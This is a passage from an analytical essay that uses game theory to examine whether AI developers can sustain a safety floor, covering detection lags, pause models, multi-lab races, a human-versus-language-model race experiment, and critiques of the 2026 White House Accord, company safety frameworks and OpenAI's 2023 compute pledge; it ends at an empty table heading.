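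Steadily rising stakes can therefore help a floor. If C, D and N all grow at a rate g, the growth offsets part of the discounting, and ρ − g replaces ρ in the formula for L*. With growth of 0.3 a year, the tolerable lag in the running example doubles from 14 months to 28. If the payoffs shrink at the same rate, the tolerable lag drops to about 9 months. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997) has a compatible result for cartels, whose most collusive prices may rise in booms when fast growth tends to continue. The temptation to cut is greatest when payoffs are high now and developers expect them to fall, for instance near the peak of an investment boom.

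Growth doesn't help if it raises only the payoff from cheating. Automated AI research could have this effect, because a month of unrestrained work would then produce a larger lead than it does today. If C and N stayed at 10 and 4 while D rose, yearly detection would stop deterring cuts once D passed 17.3. Developers who foresaw this would face the same problem as players with a declining discount factor, and the floor could unravel before D reached that level. They would do better to agree in advance on faster reviews, larger deposits or a lighter floor for later years.

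### A pause with a shrinking response time

Growing computing power can weaken an agreement even if its members don't advance their AI capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that freeze their AI capabilities but continue safety research. One country leads by six months. Both keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so after two years either could secretly advance faster than it could have at the start.

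At first, the follower would need twelve months to catch up with the frozen leader. This is longer than the six-month lead because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. After twelve months of the pause, the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up, although the gap between the countries hasn't changed.

The countries play a game with the same structure as the running example. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances without an answer from the other, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that advances secretly is caught in time with probability q, and the other then restarts its own programme. Cheating does not pay if

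2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q),

so q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. This is the ratio (D − C)/(D − N) again, with the chance of being caught in time taking the place of the discount factor.

If inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of m a month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. The shortest response time at which the agreement can work is therefore 0.383 divided by 1.5/27, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this level at month 18.9.

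| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discoveries per month needed (m) | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would leave each with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get by racing. When monitoring is just enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

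The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on assumptions that Gan calls illustrative.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

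Safety research makes the agreement last longer because it makes cooperation less risky and therefore more valuable. A high risk of catastrophe can also delay when the agreement starts to work. If Gan replaces the game's assumed risks with those from his simulation, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather tolerate a breach than restart. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research. With monitoring at its baseline cost, the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

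Other assumptions favour the agreement or make its length uncertain. The game assumes that a secret breakout by the leader always takes twelve months to reach the point where the follower can no longer respond effectively, and that inspectors never report a breach that didn't happen. It also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the frozen leader, although in Gan's simulation a leader that waits until its scheduled restart at month 36 still reaches the final level of capability first. The game covers one round of decisions at a time, so countries cannot build a reputation or punish each other in later rounds. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier.

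The shrinking response time should also apply to companies that agree to pause development but keep accumulating chips. It applies less directly to a safety floor under which they all keep developing, because a rival then has to overtake companies that are still advancing. But if the floor reserves a fixed share of compute for safety, the amount a cheating company can divert grows with its total compute.

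Gan's dates apply less well to companies. Companies with similar models resemble his near-equal countries, for which cooperation ends sooner. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for the agreement to start at the baseline cost of monitoring. On the other hand, Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing during a pause, while companies pay for chips out of sales and investment, both of which might fall sharply. Companies in the same country may also be able to use its courts, so punishment would depend less on restarting a race.

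For developers, Gan's result adds a second limit on the detection lag besides L*, because rivals must also respond before the cheat's lead becomes irreversible. With the catch-up times in Gan's example, embedded evaluators with a five-month lag would meet this limit for a little over two years. Quarterly reviews with a twelve-month lag would stop meeting it almost as soon as the pause began.

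## The number of developers, their differences and outsiders

Most examples so far have two developers with identical payoffs. Real agreements would have to cover more companies, some ahead of others, and would probably leave some out.

### From price cartels to safety floors

In the textbook price cartel, n identical firms share a monopoly profit M equally. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole market until they respond, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. So C is M/n, D is M and N is 0, and the patience threshold becomes

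δ ≥ (M − M/n) / M = 1 − 1/n.

| Number of firms | Lowest δ | Tolerable lag L* at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 14 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 8 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.5 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2 months |

An extra member reduces everyone's share of the profit and gives a cheat one more rival to take customers from.

Only part of this carries over to safety effort. A developer that skips tests doesn't win every customer immediately, because its model has to improve first and it needs chips to serve new customers. Suppose each developer still gets 10 under the floor and 4 in a race, however many there are. With two developers, one that cuts safety effort gains 6, of which 2 is money saved and 4 is business taken from its rival. If it could take 4 from every rival, D would rise to 20 with three developers and 28 with five, raising the threshold to 0.63 and 0.75. If it had only enough chips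 to take 4 in total, D would stay at 16 and the threshold at 0.50.

Larger groups also need more trust. With a one-year detection lag, a developer in the running example must be 76% sure that its rival will play grim trigger. If it has four rivals, each able to do as much damage alone as the single rival, it must be 76% sure that all four will play it. If their choices are independent, it must be 93% sure of each. A five-month lag lowers the figure to 68%.

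False alarms also become more common as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer is audited separately every quarter. Each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a developer that is complying and a 58% chance of catching one that is cheating, and any accusation makes all developers race forever.

| Number of developers | Chance of a false alarm each quarter | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
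| 2 | 10% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 40% | None |

At the running example's quarterly δ of 0.86, the floor holds with five developers but fails with six, even if cutting is no more profitable with the sixth. Developers can avoid this failure by punishing only the company whose audit indicates cutting, through a fine or a forfeited deposit. Each company's risk of a mistaken punishment then stays at 5%, however many others join.

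### Several laboratories and one prize

A prize for the winner makes the game more like a cartel again, because a developer that speeds up takes some chance of winning from every rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* analyzes this effect in a model where each laboratory devotes a fixed share of its compute, which it chooses, to capability research during a takeoff period. The period starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

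Let V be the reduction in cumulative danger when all n laboratories take a month longer. One that slows down alone achieves only V/n, but bears the whole cost of its own delay. That cost is a month's discounting, r, plus the lost chance of the prize, κπ(n − 1)/n. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Multiplying by n, a laboratory accepts the delay only if

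V ≥ nr + κπ(n − 1).

A common rule delays everyone together and leaves the odds unchanged, so it requires only V ≥ r. With three laboratories, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under a common rule.

| | Minimum V | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
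|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures assume that adding a laboratory doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. If each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure from the prize peaks at three laboratories, and each may do less research as more join. In the calibrated cases, the total risk still rises with each added laboratory, up to five.

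Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn also find that risk rises with the number of firms in their working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), each firm in their model shifts resources from safety to speed as other firms enter. They also find that limiting access to computing power can increase risk when there are few firms, because firms with more resources may spend more on safety as well as on speed.

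The two models differ on how much one company can achieve alone. In the working paper, rivals should slow down if a company credibly commits to more safety and less speed, and everyone may end up better off. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down much less than the first company does. If one of three companies cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. With a smaller prize, a slight slowdown by one company would make the others speed up.

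The next table returns to the earlier comparison of a floor on safety spending with a common limit on research for three laboratories, and adds smaller safety shares.

| Compute for safety | Research share in a race | Catastrophe in a race | Catastrophe under a common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The laboratories respond to safer conditions by racing faster, using compute that would otherwise have served customers. At a 25% safety share, they leave nothing for customers, which no real company could afford for long. The model allows this because a laboratory's payoff excludes income from customers during the takeoff period. The model may therefore overstate how much of a floor's benefit would be lost to faster racing.

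The inputs are illustrative. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance in a race is 25%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%, but there is much less risk to remove. The common rule would nearly halt capability research. If it could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, not far below the 53.6% under the 25% safety share with no limit on speed.

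Because laboratories fix their research shares at the start, none can punish another for speeding up. The results therefore show how strong a temptation a safety floor would have to overcome, but not whether the threat of punishment could overcome it.

### Leaders and laggards

When developers differ, each has its own C, D and N, and therefore its own threshold for δ. The floor holds only if δ meets the highest threshold, which could be the laggard's or the leader's.

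| | C | D | N | Lowest δ | L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laggard can catch up** | | | | | |
| Leader | 14 | 18 | 8 | 0.40 | 18 months |
| Laggard | 6 | 14 | 3 | 0.73 | 6 months |
| **Leader is near a breakthrough** | | | | | |
| Leader | 14 | 26 | 10 | 0.75 | 6 months |
| Laggard | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.43 | 17 months |

In the first case, the floor preserves a ranking that the laggard dislikes. In the second, the leader could turn a small lead into a large one, while the laggard is too far behind to gain much. At a yearly δ of 0.55, the floor fails in both cases.

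A payment can make the leader and the laggard equally tempted to cut. If the leader in the first case pays the laggard 3 a year until either sees the other cut, the laggard gets 9 under the floor and the leader gets 11. Both thresholds become 0.57, and the tolerable lag grows from six months to eleven. With a larger payment, the leader would be more tempted to cut than the laggard.

The largest firm may also be the hardest to punish. *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2002) showed that unequal capacities make collusion harder when total capacity is limited. Suppose three firms can each produce 50 units in a market for 100. If one cheats, the other two can supply everyone and leave it with nothing. If instead one firm can produce 80 units and the others 35 each, the small firms can supply only 70 between them, so the large one can still sell 30 units at the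 full price in a price war. If the firms divide the market in proportion to capacity, the patience threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.53, although total capacity is the same.

Chips could play the same part among AI developers. Rivals that lack the computing power to serve a leader's customers can't take many of them away, however fast they race. A deposit in proportion to each developer's size would make up for some of the punishment that rivals can't inflict.

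In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on races between states, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest compensating the laggard with knowledge instead of money. In their model, two states build up knowledge through research whose results arrive at random. Some discoveries turn out to harm both states, and the first state to reach "transformative" AI gains a large advantage. Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops pursuing one kind of technology and the leader shares its other discoveries.

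A regular cash payment fails in their model because the leader would eventually be so far ahead that the laggard couldn't rejoin the race. The leader would then stop paying, and the laggard, foreseeing this, refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment fails too, since the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. The yearly payment of 3 in the example above has the same weakness as their regular payment if the leader's advantage keeps growing.

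Whether the bargain works depends on the gap between the two states. When small advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out only if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are worth more and the prize for winning is also large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. When the prize for winning is large, the gap sometimes has to be in a middle range.

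Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also helped keep this number low, and that some observers think civilian help encouraged the spread of weapons technology.

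Their model doesn't include spending on safety, and it requires the laggard to abandon a line of research, while a floor requires every developer to keep a standard. For AI developers, the closest equivalent would be for the leader to share tested safety tools with any company that keeps the floor. This would make the floor cheaper for the laggard, which raises its C, and help it avoid repeating the leader's mistakes. Sharing capability research would do more to keep the laggard close to the leader, but might also speed up the race.

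### The race as an experiment

Experiments can partly answer whether people take more risks when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed a race in pairs. They played at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps, and the player in front at the end won a prize of 100. The winner could then lose everything. The probability of this rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

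From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. At 90%, two players who always chose the unsafe option could expect about 7 each, compared with 59 each for two who always played safe. Most choices were still unsafe, even though players saw each other's moves after every round and could respond immediately. The instructions gave them no chance to agree on a common standard first.

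The researchers predicted in their preregistration that players would choose more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would help explain unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The lower-risk treatment came later and drew 69% of its players from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the others, so its higher rate of unsafe play may not be due to risk alone. After controls for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between treatments were not statistically significant.

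A rival's last move was a much better predictor. In the simpler statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had made one. This resembles the retaliation that a safety floor depends on, but it also means that one developer's cut to safety could spread to others that would have preferred to keep the floor.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were ahead were less likely to switch to the unsafe option. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without a control for each player's first move (p = 0.113). In a simpler model without interactions, the estimate was reversed, with players who were ahead somewhat more likely to play unsafe. None of these tests was part of the registered plan.

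Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race. They compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models in two-player races with the 340 human sequences.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

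The opponent's previous move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while GPT-5-nano responded mainly to its position in the race. Instructions in the prompt could outweigh both factors. In the models that the researchers tested with descriptions of a company executive, changing the description from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

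The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, the closest thing to a direct test of group size. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the group grew. But the researchers tested only these two small models, with ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

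It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17%. In both the human and the machine races, only the winner was in danger, so neither study shows how players behave when one competitor's risk-taking could destroy everyone.

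### Developers outside the agreement

A developer that stays outside a safety floor can benefit from the safety work of those inside it. Environmental treaties have the same problem, because a country that keeps polluting still enjoys the cleaner air. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that when many countries share a problem, a treaty that no member wants to leave either attracts few members or achieves little more than the countries would have achieved without it.

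In a small example, ten developers each choose a level of safety effort q, which costs q²/2. Each unit of effort lowers the shared risk, which benefits each of the ten by 1. A developer acting alone chooses q = 1, and k developers that maximise their combined payoff each choose q = k.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
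| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

A developer that leaves a group of k gains (k² − 4k + 3)/2, which is positive for any group larger than three. Only three of the ten developers therefore stay in. Each of those three gets 11.5, compared with 9.5 if there were no agreement and 50 if all ten joined.

The ten developers could threaten to abandon all cooperation if anyone left, but they would have little reason to carry out the threat. After one departure, the remaining nine would each get 41.5 if they kept cooperating and 9.5 if they stopped. The renegotiation objection applies here too, and it is stronger for larger groups because they lose more by ending cooperation.

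A less demanding agreement can include everyone. Suppose each member adds only two ninths of a unit of effort for every other member. With all ten inside, each puts in 3 units and gets 25.5, the same as it would get by leaving. Members of the smaller, more demanding agreement also put in 3 units each, but only three developers join it, so the less demanding agreement does more for safety.

Benefits reserved for members, such as shared research or access to insurance, also help. To keep all ten developers in the ambitious agreement, these benefits would have to be worth 31.5 to each of them, which seems unrealistic. If members instead added half a unit for every other member, each would put in 5.5 units and get 39.9. An extra benefit of 5.6 would then be enough to keep them all in.

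Companies also have to worry that outsiders will take their customers. In Levenstein and Suslow's case studies of cartels, entry by new firms ended more cartels than anything else. Suppose an outsider takes business only from developers that keep the floor, because a developer that cuts can match the outsider's pace. With a detection lag of five months, C in the running example can fall from 10 to about 6.7 before a member gains by cutting. A floor can therefore survive some outside competition, but it can survive much less if the lag is a year, because C can then fall only to about 9.4.

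A reckless outsider also weakens the restraint that shared danger provides. When the yearly risk of disaster is 0.2 and disappears while both developers keep the floor, the tolerable lag is 23 months. If an outsider is racing anyway and keeps the risk at 0.2 whatever the members do, the danger only makes the future less certain, as a higher ending hazard would. The tolerable lag then drops to ten months, less than the 14 months with no danger. UChicago Harris describes a similar result from the working paper by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, in which firms may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not.

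Developers in other countries may be outsiders because their governments forbid them to join, or because members can't inspect them. Members could still offer them a bargain like Stafford and Trager's if each side can observe enough of what the other does.

Makers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine how their models work, so anyone can run and modify them. Once copies have spread, neither the maker nor its rivals can withdraw them, and the people who modify them have not agreed to the floor. A floor for such models would therefore have to require the safety work before release. The threat of a later race may also have little effect on a maker that earns its money from other business.

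Openness about research could work in the opposite direction. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, each would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, and its research would advance all of them and add to the danger from each. Delaying publication or withholding findings would restore part of the head start. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the laboratories published, an effect the model leaves out.

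## Existing AI safety commitments tested against the conditions

By the end of 2026, AI developers had made safety promises to the White House, foreign governments, the public and one another. A promise can sustain a safety floor only if someone can measure whether a developer has kept it, rivals learn of a breach in time to respond, the evidence is reliable enough to act on, and the developer loses something by breaking the promise.

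The table applies these tests to six voluntary commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page agreement that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. They later accepted the December deadlines for carrying it out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Paris call is a declaration that six governments and ten companies backed in November.

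| Commitment | Measurable floor? | Who checks, and how reliably | When rivals learn of a cut | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | The company's own team and an auditor it chooses | No date | Nothing stated |
| December deadlines | Only for simple steps, such as hiring an auditor | The White House; reliable for yes-or-no facts | Soon after a deadline, if anyone announces it | Nothing stated |
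| Standards Authority (planned) | Possibly, through testing standards | Auditors that it certifies | Not settled | Not settled |
| Paris call | No | Independent testers, to some extent | No date | Unclear |
| Company safety frameworks | Partly | Mostly the company itself | When the company publishes | Rivals may relax their own safeguards |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge (2023) | Yes, though loosely defined | Nobody outside | About ten months, through the press | Nothing stated |

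### The White House Accord

Under the Accord, each company should monitor its models with "robust internal controls" and have an internal team check those controls. An outside auditor should assess them independently, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. The Accord's wording is weaker than the "mandates" label that The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives these four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of national security agreements with companies points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" implement the layers. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. The companies are a little firmer at the end of the document, where, as quoted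 by The Tribune, they add that they "are committed to doing this".

The word "robust" is a bigger problem than "should". Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI regulation, noted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the Accord doesn't define "robust internal controls" or provide a way to measure them. The Accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies that do very different amounts of safety work could therefore both claim to comply, and neither could prove that the other had cut its safety work.

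The auditor's findings go to the company's board. Nothing in the four layers passes them on to rivals, so the detection lag has no upper limit even if an auditor discovers a cut within a week. The companies could limit the lag by exchanging auditors' verdicts at their regular meetings, as the lysine producers exchanged sales figures. But the Accord provides for meetings only about standards and best practices, and antitrust law may restrict what rivals can tell each other there.

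Each company also chooses its own auditor. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage because it avoids the drawbacks of government licensing. But this choice also lets a company pick an auditor who rarely finds fault. Suppose a lenient auditor wrongly reports a breach in 2% of quarters and catches a real breach 20% of the time. Even if both developers saw every report, grim trigger would need a quarterly δ of 0.862, just above the 0.861 of the running example. With the earlier auditor, who had a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 60%, grim trigger needed a δ of only 0.71, despite the more frequent false alarms.

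On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

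Hiring an auditor is the easiest of these steps to check. It is also cheap, so companies gain little by missing the deadline and will probably meet it. The minimum standards matter more, but each company writes its own, and the auditor arrives a month before they are due. The statement, as CNA reports it, gives no date for a first audit. If auditors reported once a year, the total lag would be 21 months under the earlier assumptions about confirming and responding, well beyond the tolerable 14 months.

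The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission might still punish companies that break their public commitments, which would add a fine, F, from outside the group. But the agency would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise of "robust" controls, and companies that expect enforcement have reason to promise less. The Cato Institute also worries that the sanctions are unspecified and could range from fines to an effective ban from the market. If a developer pays F with probability b after cutting safety and with probability a when it has complied, the sanction deters cutting only by (b − a)F. A government that punished companies over unrelated quarrels could therefore impose very large penalties without improving safety.

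One signatory, Nvidia, sells the chips that the others need, but none of the four layers involves Nvidia cutting off a developer that falls short. The heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A developer that lost one supplier could therefore turn to another that had not signed.

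### Pacing, a standards body and the Paris call

Seventeen days before he signed the Accord, Amodei called for a slowdown, which went much further than the Accord. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed his call. None of these endorsements specified a pace, so no developer could break them. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, observed in *Nautilus* that the Accord leaves out pacing.

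Musk suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would then gather the evidence themselves and learn almost immediately if a model had been poorly tested. But a rival gains from delaying a competitor's release, so its reports would include many false alarms unless a neutral reviewer checked them. Tests before release would also come too late to reveal cuts to safety work during training.

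Mark Zuckerberg took the opposite view, which Fladgate summarises as a belief that companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. In the running example, this means that D is below C, so a developer does worse by cutting even when its rival keeps the floor. OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of its latest model over safety concerns gives this view some support, since no agreement obliged it to. But the decision followed a run of incidents with OpenAI's own agents, so it shows what a developer does once a danger is obvious. If Zuckerberg is right, a company would give up almost nothing by accepting a precise floor.

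The planned Standards Authority comes closer to a safety floor. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor, and common standards would let rivals compare test results.

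The companies have not announced what the Authority could do to a member that fell short. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine firms or expel them, and expulsion is a severe threat because the law requires most firms that trade for the public to belong. Without a similar legal duty, an expelled AI developer could keep operating. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the administration.

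The members could use the Authority's funding to create their own sanction. Hassabis, who proposed the Authority in July, expected most of the money to come from industry, according to The Straits Times. Each company could pay several years of dues in advance, as a deposit it would forfeit if expelled.

The Paris call has a different group of signatories, which includes Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google or Meta. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that they agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, but that enforcement is unclear. Only Anthropic and OpenAI therefore belong to all three arrangements. Meta has signed only the Accord, the least demanding of the three, and its absence from the others could weaken them even if every member complied.

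### Company frameworks as strategies

The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Some frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if rivals do. When OpenAI announced a revised Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework contains a broader reservation, that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

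In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards were not ready for a more dangerous model, whatever its rivals did. Under the new version, it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace. It has also said that it would slow down if others verifiably did the same.

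Each of these positions resembles a strategy in the running example.

| Strategy | Start by | If the rival cuts | Best reply for a patient rival | If both follow the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause whatever rivals do | Keeping | Keep | Cut, for 16 a year | 10 each |
| Relax if rivals relax | Keeping | Cut | Keep, if the lag is short enough | 10 each |
| Slow down if rivals do | Cutting | Cut | Keep first, if the response comes soon enough | 4 each |

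Anthropic's old pledge did not deter rivals from cutting their safety measures, because it bound Anthropic whatever they did. Dropping the pledge could in theory have strengthened a common floor, because a developer that responds to a rival's cuts with its own gives the rival a reason not to make them. But Anthropic's new position is closer to waiting for others to slow down first, and if two developers both do that, they will keep racing.

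One of them could go first. Suppose it starts to keep the floor while its rival takes a time t to verify this and follow. If the rival has not followed by then, the first developer goes back to racing. With a probability q that the rival follows, going first is worthwhile if

e^(−ρt)[10q + 4(1 − q)] ≥ 4,

so q must be at least (2/3)(e^(ρt) − 1). At ρ = 0.6, the first developer must be 19% sure of its rival if verification takes five months, and 55% sure if it takes a year. Fast verification therefore helps to start a floor as well as to protect one. The companies could also avoid the problem by agreeing on a date on which all of them begin.

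OpenAI's clause looks more like grim trigger, but the word "may" makes the punishment uncertain. Let w be the chance that OpenAI would relax its safeguards enough to bring a cheat's payoff down from 16 to 4 a year. After the detection lag, the cheat can then expect 4w + 16(1 − w) a year. To deter cheating, w must be at least 64% if the lag is five months and at least 91% if it is a year. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which is good for safety but softens the punishment, because the rival keeps part of its advantage.

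The trigger weakens deterrence further. Only the release of a dangerous system without proper safeguards sets it off, so a rival can cut safety work on an unreleased model without a response. The clause also applies to "another" developer, which might be a foreign company or a maker of open-weight models that never agreed to anything and may not care how OpenAI reacts. Its release would lower OpenAI's safeguards even though OpenAI's threat had deterred no one, and the most careless developer could gradually set the standard for the rest.

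A company that wants to cut safeguards for its own reasons can use such a clause as an excuse, because it decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and gains from deciding that they are not. OpenAI's promise to announce any change helps, since rivals would learn of the cut immediately and could dispute the reason for it. The clause would be a stronger deterrent and harder to use as an excuse if an independent reviewer had to confirm the rival's breach before anyone relaxed their safeguards, and if the company committed to a definite response and to restoring its safeguards once the rival did.

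### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

OpenAI's one numerical promise was much clearer than the Accord. In July 2023, it announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date to this problem over four years.

The promise covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 1% of it after three years. The four-year period had no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could give the team very little at first and still claim that it would catch up by 2027. Nobody outside the company could check how much compute the team received.

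The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

About ten months passed between the pledge and these reports. If rivals had then needed three months to respond, the detection lag would have been thirteen months, just within the limit in the running example. Rivals did not respond, because none had promised a share of its own compute in return and OpenAI had agreed to no penalty. The evidence also became public only because a senior researcher happened to leave and was willing to describe a specific shortage.

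A better numerical floor would apply to the compute a developer uses each quarter, so that the floor grows with the company and no developer can postpone the work for years.

### What the law adds

Outside enforcement can shorten the detection lag L, raise the detection rate b or add a fine F. Laws in California, New York and the European Union do all three to some extent.

| Law | Dates | Speed of discovery | Quality of evidence | Largest fine |
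|---|---|---|---|---|
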